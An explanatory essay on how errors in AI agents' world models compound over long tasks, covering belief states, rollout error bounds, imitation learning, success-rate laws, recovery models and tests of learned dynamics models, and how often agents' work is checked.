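# How errors in an AI agent's world model build up over long tasks, and how long agents should act unchecked

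## World models, rollouts and an agent's beliefs about its environment

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal by taking actions in some environment, such as running code, editing records, sending messages or moving a robot's arm. Most recent agents use a large language model (LLM) to choose the actions. To choose well, an agent needs some picture of its surroundings and of how its actions will change them, which researchers call a world model. The idea goes back at least to 1943, when the psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that living things carry working models of the physical world in their minds and try out actions in those models before taking them.

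World models contain mistakes, and on a long task the mistakes interact. A mistaken belief about the environment leads to a wrong action, the action changes the environment in a way the agent doesn't record, and the agent then bases its next decision on a less accurate model. This growth of error, as earlier errors feed into later predictions or decisions, is called compounding error.

Anyone who uses an agent has to decide how long it may act before a person or an independent program checks its work. In a three-step task, a wrong belief can affect only a few later steps, and whoever reads the result may well catch it. If the task takes three hundred steps, most of the work can depend on that belief, and repairing the error means going back through everything that relied on it. Frequent checks limit the damage but reduce the time the agent saves.

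### Three forms of world model

The term "world model" has no settled meaning. *World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, found it applied to planning models for game-playing agents, video generators with no notion of action, and language models whose internal representations may or may not encode causes. *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) requires a world model to predict how a robot and its surroundings change under actions, which excludes systems that merely produce plausible video. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, counts any learned representation that captures enough of an environment's structure, state or dynamics to support understanding, prediction or decisions. The broad definition is more useful for the question of unchecked action. Here, a world model is whatever an agent uses to represent the state of its environment and predict what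 its actions will do, a definition that covers three quite different kinds of system.

A *learned dynamics model* predicts the next state from the current state and an action. For a robot arm, the state might be the angle and speed of each joint, and the action might be a command to the motors. The model then predicts the angles and speeds a fraction of a second later. Engineers fit such a model to recordings of real movement, typically by minimizing its error on the next step.

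A *video world model* predicts the next frames of a scene. Google DeepMind's Genie 3, for example, generates an explorable environment frame by frame in response to navigation commands. If a user walks down a corridor, turns round and walks back, the model has to show the same door that was there before, without a real corridor as a reference.

An *LLM agent's running beliefs* are the least tidy form of world model. Such an agent often has no separate simulator, and its picture of the environment is in its context, the text that the model processes before each step. This text includes the instructions, the earlier actions, the replies from its tools and any notes it has written. "Belief" here is a technical word for an estimate stored this way and implies nothing about inner experience. An agent that handles a company's purchasing might believe that the price list in a shared folder is current,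 that its message to a supplier was sent, and that a certain order is still open. Any of these beliefs could be false, and the agent would still act on it.

### State, observation and belief in an office task

In office software, an agent can form a false belief even when every tool works as designed. *World of Workflows* (Gupta, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a test environment built on ServiceNow, a platform that companies use to manage equipment, staff accounts and support requests. The environment contains more than 4,000 business rules and 55 active workflows, which are automatic procedures that run when certain records change. In one example, an agent has to assign two devices, D and E, to an employee, User X. Both devices require a security clearance equal to the one X holds.

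The *state* of this environment is the content of every record in every table at a given moment. An *action* is one call to a tool with its parameters filled in, such as "assign device D to User X". An *observation* is what the call returns, which may be a success message, an error code, or a record the agent asked for. The environment is *partially observable* because the observation leaves out most of the state. For example, Gupta and colleagues list 88 database changes across four tables for one logged action, and an ordinary tool reply omits such side effects.

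When the agent assigns device D, X holds more than three devices, which triggers a workflow that lowers X's clearance by one level. The lower clearance triggers another workflow, which takes away any device X is no longer cleared for. The agent receives a success message. It then assigns device E, believing X's clearance is unchanged, and breaks the rule it was trying to follow. Both assignments looked correct to the agent, but the second was wrong because of an effect of the first that the agent had not seen.

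What should the agent have held in mind instead? Decision theory has a precise answer, the *belief state*: an estimate of the parts of the environment that the agent cannot currently see. In its full form it is a probability for every possible state, given the whole history of actions and observations. After each action *a* and observation *o*, the agent revises it by this rule:

new belief in s′ ∝ P(o | s′) × Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) × old belief in s

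The sum on the right is a prediction of where the action would have led from each state *s* that the agent considered possible. The factor P(o | s′) corrects this prediction by raising the weight of states that make the actual observation likely. The symbol ∝ means that the agent then rescales the weights so that they add up to one.

Suppose X's clearance was level 3 and the agent, based on what it knows about the software, gives a 30% chance that the assignment lowered it to level 2. The software then returns a success message, but it would have returned the same message in either case, so the agent's belief stays at 70 to 30. Reading X's record would show the current level. An observation corrects a belief only to the extent that it would have been different if the belief were false, and a success message is often the same either way.

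LLM agents rarely keep probabilities like these. *Belief Memory* (2026) criticises existing agent memory systems for turning partial evidence into definite conclusions and storing them as fact. A note that reads "User X: clearance 3" omits the uncertainty that would have prompted the agent to check again.

Gupta and colleagues measured how much the missing information reduces agents' success. They gave four leading models of late 2025 the same 50 tasks, averaging about 13 steps, once with ordinary tool replies and once with a log of every database change added. A run counted as a full success if the agent reached the goal and broke no constraint. The models fully succeeded on 2% to 8% of the tasks with tool replies alone, and on 14% to 30% with the log. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained most, rising from 4% to 30%. The rates without the log represent only one to four tasks per model, and the benchmark's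 designers deliberately built hidden workflows into it, so ordinary office work would probably show a smaller gap. Stronger models have also replaced all four. The difference between the two conditions is more informative than the success rates themselves. Every model did better with the log, but the best still failed on 70% of the tasks, so missing information was only part of the problem.

### Rollouts, and whether anything corrects them

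A *rollout* is a chain of predictions in which each predicted state becomes the input for the next. Write *f* for the model, s₀ for the true starting state and a₀, a₁, a₂ for the actions. The first prediction is f(s₀, a₀). The second applies *f* to that result and a₁, and the third applies *f* to the second result and a₂. The weather model GraphCast forecasts this way, repeatedly using its predictions of hundreds of atmospheric variables as input. Only the first prediction starts from the true state. The *one-step error* is the error of a single prediction made from a correct starting state. A model can have a very low one-step error and still be badly wrong after fifty steps. How much the error grows depends on the system and can be calculated. The *horizon* is how far ahead the rollout, or a task, runs.

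A system runs *open loop* when it predicts or acts without new observations, and *closed loop* when it corrects its picture of the environment with each new observation. Many robots combine the two. In model predictive control, as Zhu describes it, the agent uses its model to plan a sequence of actions, carries out only the first, takes a new observation and plans again. The rollout inside the planner is open loop, but it only has to be accurate for a short time because the next rollout starts from a new observation.

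When developers train an agent inside the same dynamics model, no data from the real environment corrects a simulated trajectory as it unfolds. Dreamer agents, for example, learn from trajectories that their own model generates. Video world models have the same problem when they generate long scenes. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) warns that their videos can look convincing over short stretches while errors in object permanence, physical contact and cause and effect accumulate over the whole scene.

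An LLM agent falls between these cases. Almost every action returns an observation, so formally the loop is closed, but each observation corrects only the beliefs it bears on. The agent in the ServiceNow example received two observations and stayed wrong about X's clearance through both, so it was running open loop on that fact, although it could have checked again. *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (Kumar, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) separates *pragmatic* actions, which move a task forward, from *epistemic* actions, which gather information. Its example is a driver about to change lanes. A simulator may predict futures in which the lane is clear, but the driver needs to know that nobody has checked the blind spot.

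It is doubtful that LLM agents take enough epistemic actions unprompted. Kumar and colleagues cite several studies in which LLMs struggled to keep their beliefs up to date on long, partially observable tasks. They also cite an experiment by Qian and colleagues in which agents with access to a perfect simulator often failed to use it when it would have helped. That experiment tested whether agents predict outcomes, not whether they recheck their environment, but the two habits seem related. Some developers now instruct agents to recheck. The prompt for a ServiceNow agent in *Safe, Persistent, and Evolving Agent Harness for Understanding Partially Observable Worlds* (2026) requires the agent to inspect objective evidence after every change, because a success code does not prove that every requested field was saved.

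This limits how far findings about one form of world model apply to another. Results on open-loop rollouts apply directly to simulators and, with some adjustment, to video models. For an LLM agent, they apply at most to beliefs the agent has stopped checking. An agent that rereads a file before each edit can be wrong about the file at one step and right at the next, whereas an uncorrected rollout has no reliable way to recover. The errors also differ in kind, since a predicted joint angle can be slightly off and get gradually worse, while a price list is either current or out of date.

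The LLM agent is worse off in another respect, because acting on a false belief changes the real environment, whereas a developer can discard a simulated trajectory that has gone wrong. A later observation may correct the agent's belief, but it can't undo an action such as sending the message to the supplier.

### Three measures of length

Claims that an agent can handle "long" tasks, or that errors grow "over time", are ambiguous, and this has caused much confusion.

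Length can be measured in *steps*, where a step is one action and the observation that follows it or, for a simulator, one prediction. Steps are the natural unit for compounding error because each one can introduce a mistake that carries into later steps. Developers also often set limits in steps. For example, the agents in *Agent-BRACE* (2026) work until they reach the goal or exhaust a step budget.

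*Clock time* is how long the run lasts. It matters because other people and programs keep changing the environment while the agent works, and because it determines how soon a person could step in. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how long Claude Code, the company's coding agent, worked before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The median stretch was about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of stretches lasted over 45 minutes in early January 2026, nearly double the figure three months earlier.

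*Human working time* is how long a skilled person would need for the agent's task. METR, an organisation that tests what AI agents can do, uses it for a widely quoted figure, the 50% time horizon, which is the human working time of tasks that an agent is predicted to complete half the time. The figure describes how difficult a task is, but readers often mistake it for how long an agent can run alone. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explicitly rejects that reading, as does a note by one of the measure's main authors that METR (2026) published in January. On tasks that they complete, agents are typically several times faster than people, largely because they take fewer actions.

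No fixed rate converts one measure into another. METR estimates that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 would fail half the time on tasks that take a human nearly five hours, while about one in a thousand Claude Code runs lasts longer than about 42 minutes. Anthropic cites both figures but cautions that they are not directly comparable. A manager who relied on METR's estimate to let an agent run unattended for five hours would be confusing human working time with the agent's running time, and overlooking the expected 50% failure rate.

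Adding up hours can also mislead. METR does not count a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them in parallel. Errors do not compound across such problems either, because a mistake in one does not affect the others. But a mistake made early in debugging a complex system can misdirect every later fix.

### Autonomy as the distance between checks

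Autonomy here means how much an agent may do between outside checks, and none of the three measures captures it. An agent that runs for eight hours, with a reviewer who checks it every ten minutes and can stop it, has less autonomy than one that runs for an hour without review.

A long Claude Code session may still give the agent very little autonomy, because by default the user must approve every action. Anthropic found that newer users switched to automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners. They had moved from checking each action in advance to watching the agent and stepping in when needed, which lets it take more actions between checks even if the session is no longer.

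An agent's world model has to be checked from outside the agent. Rereading a file is useful because it lets the agent check its beliefs about that file, but the agent decides what to reread, and judges what it finds, with the same world model that may be wrong. Asking a person a question brings in someone else, but the agent still chooses when to ask. Claude Code stopped to ask more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic interprets this as a sign of some calibration, but warns that the stops may not come at the right moments. In the ServiceNow example, nothing in the agent's context suggested a problem, so it had no reason to ask.

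## Calculating how fast errors grow with the number of steps

How fast errors build up depends on how one mistake affects later steps. In some systems its effect fades, in others it grows with every step, and sometimes a single mistake spoils the whole run. Four simple growth laws cover most of these cases, and each needs only two or three measured quantities. The laws predict different things (a distance, a cost, a chance of success and a share of runs off track), so their results are not comparable. All four measure task length in steps.

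### Error in a simulated state

Suppose an engineer has a learned dynamics model of a robot arm. Write e(t) for the distance between the predicted state and the true state after *t* steps. At the next step the model adds a new one-step error of at most ε. It also starts from a state that is already wrong by e(t), and one step of the dynamics can multiply that gap by at most some factor *L*. Adding the two gives

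e(t+1) ≤ L·e(t) + ε

Mathematicians call *L* the Lipschitz constant: the largest factor by which one step can multiply the distance between two states, given the same action. A rollout that starts from the true state has an error of at most ε after one step, ε(1 + L) after two and ε(1 + L + L²) after three. After *H* steps the series adds up to

e(H) ≤ ε(L^H − 1)/(L − 1)

or simply εH when L = 1. Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, proved a version that also covers random dynamics, where the distance is between the predicted and true probability distributions over states. They also showed that *L* can be the smaller of two constants, the model's and the real system's.

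With a one-step error of 0.01 and a rollout of 50 steps, the bound is about 0.1 for L = 0.9, 0.5 for L = 1, and about 11.6 for L = 1.1, which is more than a thousand times the one-step error.

When *L* is below 1, the dynamics are *contracting*, meaning nearby states move closer together, and the total error never exceeds ε/(1 − *L*), however long the rollout. For example, a door with a damper closes from any starting angle, so a small error in the angle fades. When *L* is 1, old errors neither fade nor grow, and new ones add to them, roughly as when a robot estimates its position by counting wheel turns. When *L* is above 1, the dynamics are *expanding*. If a pencil is balanced on its tip, for example, a tiny difference in tilt soon becomes a large one.

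In an expanding system, improving the model's accuracy adds few steps to the horizon. If the engineer can tolerate an error of 1, the bound for *L* = 1.1 reaches that limit after about 25 steps. Halving the one-step error extends this to only 32 steps, whereas at *L* = 1 it would double the horizon from 100 steps to 200. *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) analyzes expanding models only when *L* is just above 1, and it offers no useful guarantee when *L* is far above 1.

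The formula gives an upper bound, and the actual error is often far lower. One reason is that the worst pair of states sets *L*. Asadi and colleagues describe an agent moving around a small grid with obstacles. If two copies of the agent stand in neighbouring cells and both try to move up, an obstacle may block one and leave them two cells apart, so *L* = 2. With a one-step error of 0.01 cells, the bound after 50 steps is about 11 trillion cells, although no error can exceed the size of the grid. Another reason is that errors can cancel. If the one-step errors at *L* = 1 point in random directions, their typical total after 50 steps is about 0.07, well below the bound of 0.5. The bound is exact in the worst case for deterministic linear systems, where every error can point in the same direction.

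The calculated figure can also be too low. The proof assumes a one-step error of at most ε at *every* state and action, but engineers usually measure the average error over recorded data. A long rollout can reach states missing from that data, where the model may be much less accurate. The proof also assumes that the actions are fixed in advance. If a controller chooses them from the predicted state, the real and simulated runs soon receive different actions, and *L* has to describe the controller and the system together. Finally, the law requires a meaningful distance between states, so it is hard to apply to beliefs that are simply true or false.

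### Copying an expert

Unfamiliar states are also the main problem in imitation learning, where a developer trains a *policy* (a rule for choosing actions) to copy an expert. In the simplest method, behaviour cloning, the developer records the expert at work and trains the policy to predict the expert's action in each recorded state. Once the policy runs by itself, its own actions determine which states it reaches.

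Suppose the policy chooses a different action from the expert in a fraction ε of the states that the expert visits, and each step of a *T*-step task carries a penalty between 0 and 1. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) starts from an earlier result by Ross and Bagnell that the policy's total penalty is at most T²ε higher than the expert's. The policy can make its first mistake at any of the *T* steps, with a probability of about ε at each. That mistake may take it into states it never trained on, where it can go wrong at every remaining step, of which there are at most *T*. With ε = 0.001, the extra penalty is at most 10 over 100 steps and at most 40 over 200.

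Ross and colleagues quote an example in which mistakes do grow quadratically. A predictor learns each item of a sequence from the correct previous item, but when it runs it has to use its own previous output, a mismatch called exposure bias. With an error rate of 0.001, their formula gives about 4.7 expected mistakes in 100 steps and 17.7 in 200, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the mistakes. With correct inputs throughout, the expected numbers would be 0.1 and 0.2. The growth stops being quadratic in very long sequences because the predictor's error rate levels off near one half.

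Their remedy, DAgger, trains the policy on the states it reaches itself. The developer runs the current policy, asks the expert what the right action would have been in each state, adds the answers to the training data and trains again. If the policy then errs in a fraction ε of its *own* states, the extra cost over *T* steps is at most *uTε*, where *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the expert's remaining cost. This bound grows linearly with *T* only if mistakes can be repaired, so that *u* doesn't grow with *T*. For a car that drifts from the centre of its lane, *u* is small because a good driver steers back within a few steps. With *u* = 5 and ε = 0.001, the extra cost is at most 0.5 over 100 steps and 1 over 200. For a car that goes over a cliff, *u* is about as large as the number of steps left, and the bound is quadratic again.

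Later work has narrowed the conditions for quadratic growth. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) analysed behaviour cloning with the logarithmic loss, the standard training objective of language models. They assumed that the policy class can represent the expert exactly and that the policy uses the same parameters at every step. If the expert always acts the same way in a given state, the chance that the policy deviates at any point in a run depends on the number of demonstrations and the complexity of the policy class, but not directly on the run's length. A deviation can still affect up to *T* steps, so the total error grows linearly with *T*, even if the expert is not consulted again after the demonstrations. In their experiments with a simulated walker and an Atari game, the normalised gap between the policy's performance and the expert's did not widen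 as runs got longer. Quadratic growth remains possible for experts that act partly at random.

A robot's errors can grow faster than quadratically. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that when actions are continuous quantities, such as motor forces, a simple smooth policy's errors can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even if the expert and the system are both stable. Continuous actions allow tiny errors, such as slightly too much force, that can't occur when choosing between a few buttons. Behaviour cloning avoids the exponential growth if the expert's demonstrations are spread widely enough around the ideal path.

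### Success when every step must be right

Often the question is simply whether the agent finishes the task. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, no step's outcome affects another's, and nobody repairs a mistake, then the chance of getting through *t* steps is

p × p × … × p = p^t

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this round to find the length at which the success rate drops to a chosen level *s*:

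H = ln(s)/ln(p)

At p = 0.99 the chance of success falls to one half after 69 steps, and at p = 0.999 after 693. Raising step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% therefore lets an agent take on tasks ten times longer with the same chance of success, although the gain looks small on a benchmark of short questions. Requiring 90% success instead of 50% reduces the limit to about 10 steps at p = 0.99, or 105 at p = 0.999. To reach 90% success on a 300-step task, the agent can average no more than about one error in 2,850 steps.

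Real tasks deviate from this law in both directions. Suppose the average step accuracy is 0.99, but half the tasks are so easy that the agent makes no mistakes, and its step accuracy on the other half is 0.98. After 69 steps, 62% of runs are still free of errors, compared with the 50% the law predicts. After 300 steps, the share is 50% rather than the predicted 5%, and nearly all the error-free runs are on easy tasks. Applying the law to the average accuracy over a mixture of tasks therefore underestimates how many long runs stay free of errors.

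Accuracy that falls during a run has the opposite effect. Sinha and colleagues found that models became less accurate at later steps, partly because long contexts are harder to use and partly because of self-conditioning, a language model's tendency to make more errors when its context contains its own earlier errors. When this happens, step accuracy measured on the first few steps overestimates accuracy over the whole run.

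### LeCun's argument and the replies

The best-known use of this law is an argument against language models. LLMs are *autoregressive*, meaning they produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. In 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued that such models must go wrong. In *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, LeCun (2024) supposes that each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers. An answer of *n* tokens is then correct with probability (1 − e)^n, which shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. On the slide, he calls the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)". By September 2025, LeCun's slides stated the assumption that errors are independent, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

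The algebra is right, but the forecast is hard to reconcile with the length of answers models can write. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, calculates that the chance of a correct answer would fall to 50% after about 70 tokens if *e* were 1%, and after about 700 if it were 0.1%. Models often write coherent answers much longer than that.

Many people have replied that errors are not final. In *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed*, a discussion on the LessWrong forum, one commenter wrote that a model reasoning step by step can write down a wrong answer and then correct it, so the probability of error can go down as well as up. Experiments partly support this. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) describes tests in which researchers inserted errors into the mathematical reasoning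 of models with 7 billion to 671 billion parameters. Every model corrected some of the errors, but all except DeepSeek's R1 became noticeably less accurate.

LeCun could answer that a corrected error never took the text outside the set of correct answers, so *e* should count only errors that the model can't recover from. This keeps the formula but weakens the argument, because nobody can infer this *e* from a model's ordinary error rate, and it may be tiny. If *e* is the chance of an unrecoverable error given that none has happened yet, errors no longer have to be independent. The argument then depends on *e* not falling towards zero as the answer gets longer.

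In *Beyond Exponential Decay*, Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) argue that the chance of error does fall for most tokens. They cite work suggesting that only 5% to 10% of tokens depend on distant context, while grammar and the surrounding text largely determine the rest. If only 90 tokens in a 1,000-token text were risky, each with a 1% chance of error, the whole text would be correct 40% of the time, against 0.004% if all 1,000 were risky. But if the share of risky tokens stays fixed as the text gets longer, the chance that the whole text is correct still falls exponentially, only more slowly. To avoid exponential decline, the number of risky tokens must grow more slowly than the text or stop growing. Arbuzov and colleagues assume that it does, and they acknowledge that nobody has measured all the quantities in their model on one benchmark.

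Results on training support a middle position. Next-token prediction is a form of behaviour cloning, so the analysis by Foster and colleagues applies to it, and under their assumptions error need not grow with length. Real models may fail to meet those assumptions, because no model represents the distribution of human text exactly. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, proved that in this case every training objective that adds up errors token by token can, in the worst case, amplify the unavoidable error at least in proportion to the sequence length. A modified objective keeps the growth close to that minimum. Longer sequences can therefore have more error, but much less than exponential decay would produce.

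Some failures on long tasks happen because the model never learned to plan, not because errors accumulated. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) describes a model that must find a path through a graph. During training it always sees the correct earlier nodes, so it learns to read off each node from the previous one and never learns to choose the first. It could complete the path perfectly if given the right first node. Checking such a model more often during a run would not teach it to plan, though backtracking may well fix errors that do accumulate.

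LeCun's proposed alternative is a planner that repeatedly applies a learned world model. This is a rollout, so the Lipschitz bound applies to it. The planner can limit the error by observing and replanning frequently, but an LLM agent can also take new observations. LeCun's argument remains a fair warning about systems where nothing catches mistakes, but it gives no reason to expect the same decline when mistakes can be repaired.

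### Runs that can recover

A model with repair needs one more quantity. Suppose that a run on track goes off track with chance ε at each step, and that a run off track returns with chance *r*. If *x* is the share of runs off track, then each step takes a share ε(1 − x) off track and brings a share rx back. The two flows balance when

x = ε/(ε + r)

With an error rate of ε = 0.01 and a repair rate of r = 0.1, the share of runs off track rises to 6% after 10 steps and 8% after 20, then levels off at about 9%. A run of 3,000 steps is therefore as likely to be on track at its end as a run of 300. Under the product law with the same error rate, only 5% of runs would still be on track after 300 steps. Doubling the repair rate or halving the error rate reduces the long-run share off track to the same level, just under 5%.

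Longer runs still contain more off-track steps, on average about 27 in 300 steps and about 270 in 3,000. If the agent is editing customer records, each of these steps can leave a wrong entry behind. Getting back on track should therefore count as a repair only if the agent also fixes those entries.

The share off track stays level only if ε and *r* stay constant. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) sketches a case in which each earlier error adds *c* to the failure chance of every later step. If the starting rate is *q*, the failure chance at step *t* is roughly q(1 + c)^(t−1). With q = 0.01 and c = 0.05, it would reach about 11% by step 50. The formula is a qualitative approximation, and the paper does not fit it to data, but it shows how a run can keep deteriorating even if no single error is fatal.

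The repair rate *r* is harder to measure than it seems. Noorain, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents*, gave language models chains of tool calls in which later calls depended on earlier results. They ran each chain once with a correct history and once with the model's own history. On six-call tasks, the small model Llama 3.1 8B got 57% of calls right with a correct history but only 18% with its own. None of 580 wrong steps was followed by a correct step, which suggests a repair rate of zero.

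The scoring method made that result inevitable. A call counted as correct only if it matched a fixed answer, and after one mistake the model no longer had the information to work out that answer. Without repair, the chain reduces to the product law, so a benchmark scored this way will seem to confirm p^t for any agent. Noorain and colleagues rescored the same outputs, giving credit for calls that continued correctly from the value the model had. Earlier errors now lowered accuracy by about 15% in one small model and 32% in another, with wide uncertainty. A benchmark can be used to estimate a repair rate only if its scoring allows for repair.

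Records of agent runs suggest that agents miss many opportunities to recover from errors. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, used an LLM to annotate 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but no response removed the error. Because the sample contains only failures, it can't give a repair rate for agents in general. It does suggest that *r* can be low because agents ignore evidence as well as because they lack it.

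Some errors have no repair at all, such as a payment to the wrong account or a deleted file without a copy. Suppose each step has a chance *d* of such an error, whether or not the run is on track. The chance that a long run is on track at its end is then about

(1 − d)^t × r/(ε + r)

With d = 0.001 and the earlier values of ε and *r*, this is 86% after 50 steps, 67% after 300 and 33% after 1,000. Repairable errors reduce it by the same 9% at every length beyond the first few dozen steps, while the rare unrecoverable ones bring back the exponential decline. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) fits chains of this general type to records of agent runs, with task success and fatal failure as the two possible endings.

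Unrecoverable errors may be more likely when a run is already off track, because a false belief can lead the agent to pay the wrong account, for example. If they happen only while a run is off track, with a 1% chance per step, half of all runs have one within about 830 steps. Faster repair makes these errors less likely because runs spend less time off track. Doubling the repair rate to 0.2 raises the 830 steps to about 1,500.

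### Which law to try first

The choice depends mainly on what happens after a mistake. If an agent takes both reversible and irreversible actions, estimating *ε*, *r* and *d* separately is safer than combining them in one error rate.

| System | Law to try first | What to measure | What most often breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned simulator running open loop (for video, only a rough guide) | ε(L^H − 1)/(L − 1) | One-step error and *L* in the states that rollouts reach | States outside the training data |
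| Policy that copies an expert | T²ε, or uTε if it trained on the states it reaches itself | Disagreement with the expert, and the cost of one wrong action | Continuous actions or unstable dynamics |
| Process in which any mistake spoils the result | p^t | Step accuracy late in the run as well as early | Tasks of uneven difficulty |
| LLM agent that can check and repair its work | (1 − d)^t × r/(ε + r) | Rates of error, repair and unrecoverable error | Errors that make further errors more likely |

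## Measuring multi-step error in learned dynamics models

The error bound for a simulated state depends on the worst one-step error and the worst stretching factor, and an engineer usually knows neither. The engineer can instead compare the model's rollouts with recordings of the real system. Researchers in reinforcement learning, which trains a policy by trial and error to maximize reward, have used such comparisons to study how far ahead a learned model remains useful.

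### The test procedure

The basic test has four steps:

1. Before training, set aside whole recorded trajectories. Splitting the data by single steps would leave near-copies of the test data in the training set.
2. Start the model from a true recorded state and give it the recorded actions, but let it use its own predictions as input.
3. At each step, measure the distance between the predicted and the true state. Repeat from many starting states.
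4. Plot this error against the number of steps, together with the one-step error at the same points and the error of a naive prediction, such as "nothing changes".

In *SkyJEPA*, Rao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran such a test on models of a quadrotor, a drone with four propellers. They simulated 20,000 ten-second flights, each recorded at 20 steps per second, and kept a tenth of them for testing. To separate compounding from ordinary inaccuracy, they divided the rollout error at each step by the one-step error at the same step. A ratio near 1 means that feeding predictions back into the model added almost no error. For a model that predicts the next state directly, the ratio passed 1 after about 12 steps and reached 2.4 after 60 steps, or three seconds of flight. The ratio has to be read alongside the error itself, because a model with a low ratio can still be inaccurate. A model with a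 one-step error of 0.5 and a rollout error of 0.7 has a ratio of only 1.4, but it is far less accurate than a model with errors of 0.01 and 0.024, whose ratio is 2.4.

A state usually mixes units such as metres, degrees and metres per second, so the raw errors can't simply be added. Lambert, Pister and Calandra (2022), in *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*, rescaled every variable to run from 0 to 1 before computing the squared error, so a squared error of 0.01 corresponds to an error of 10% of a variable's range. They plotted the median and 95th percentile, which are more informative than an average when a few rollouts diverge wildly.

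The choice of starting states affects the measured error because some parts of a task are easier to predict than others. In the simulated robots that Lambert and colleagues tested, one-step error fell as a run went on because the controllers brought the robots to rest near a target. A test that started only from these late states would underestimate the model's error over the whole task.

The recorded actions also make the test easier than actual use, where a controller chooses each action from the predicted state. When Lambert and colleagues let the controller do this, the error rose about tenfold on all three simulated robots. An engineer who plans to use the model with a controller should also plot the error with the controller choosing the actions.

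### What determines the error curve

Lambert and colleagues studied why errors compound in some systems and not in others. Their main test system was an artificial one whose state was three numbers. Each step multiplied the state by a matrix, then added the effect of a random action and a little noise. The matrix's eigenvalues, which control engineers call poles, determine whether a disturbance dies out (poles below 1) or grows (poles above 1), much as *L* does in the error bound. For each pole value, they trained neural networks on 100 trajectories and tested them on 100 others. They also used simulations of a cart balancing a rod, a robot arm and a quadrotor, and recordings from a real 27-gram quadrotor and a real four-legged robot.

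When the poles of the artificial system were well below 1, errors settled at a steady level within a short horizon instead of compounding. This level was similar for all poles below 0.25. As the poles approached 1, the error rose steeply, and above 1 it grew too fast to plot. More noise raised the error but did not make it grow faster. Increasing the state from 3 variables to 81 had little effect on the growth, as long as the researchers limited how strongly the variables could amplify one another. Neither the size of the network nor training data beyond the first ten trajectories had much effect. Lambert and colleagues concluded that the system's own dynamics influence the shape and size of the error most strongly.

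The design of the artificial system favoured this conclusion. Each trajectory had its own random matrices and shared only the poles with the others, so no network could learn the exact dynamics of the trajectories it was tested on. A better model could therefore improve predictions only a little, and a linear fit or a constant prediction of zero did about as well as the networks. On the simulated robots, the choice of model sometimes mattered a lot, but no type of model was best on all of them.

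Error often levelled off after an initial rise, usually when the predictions were already useless for control. The Lorenz system, a standard example of chaos that the researchers also tested, shows why. Two nearly identical states soon separate, but both stay within a limited region, so the error can't grow beyond the size of that region. A flat error curve can therefore mean that the model's predictions no longer have any relation to the true state. If the curve has also reached the naive baseline, the model predicts no better than a guess at that horizon.

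Newer work has found that model design has larger effects. On one set of simulated drone flights, Rao and colleagues cut the average position error to a sixth by changing only the model. In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025) modelled a simulated running robot. The predicted states grew out of control after about ten steps, but stayed bounded when the model included layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network to a fixed size. An unstable system still limits how far ahead anyone can predict, but a badly designed model may also cause a rollout to diverge.

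The sampling rate also affects the curve. On the real 27-gram quadrotor, models trained on data recorded less often predicted more accurately over the same number of steps, even though those steps covered more time. Lambert and colleagues suggest that this is because the drone moves further between readings, so sensor noise hides less of the movement. Horizons measured in steps are hard to compare between studies unless the length of a step is known.

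### Model exploitation

A model can pass this test and still lead a planner to choose bad actions. The test measures error on actions somebody has already taken, whereas a planner searches for the actions with the highest predicted reward. Some of these actions look good only because the model is wrong about them. Reinforcement learning researchers call this *model exploitation*. It requires no intent and results from choosing the highest of many imperfect estimates.

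Suppose a model is accurate for 99.9% of possible plans but greatly overrates the remaining 0.1%. These rare mistakes barely change the average error. But if a planner compares 512 random plans, the number Rao and colleagues used on their drone, there is a 40% chance that at least one is overrated, and the planner will probably choose it. Small errors can also make the planner overrate the plan it chooses. If 1,000 plans are each worth 10 points, and the model's estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 1, the best-looking plan will seem to be worth about 13.

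The planner can also reach states where no one has measured the model's error. Lambert and colleagues found that a model is more accurate where it has more training data, which may not be in the states that matter for the task. A model of a walking robot might be very accurate at normal walking speeds but wrongly predict that a violent kick would move the robot forward without penalty. Testing the model on held-out recordings of normal walking would not reveal this error.

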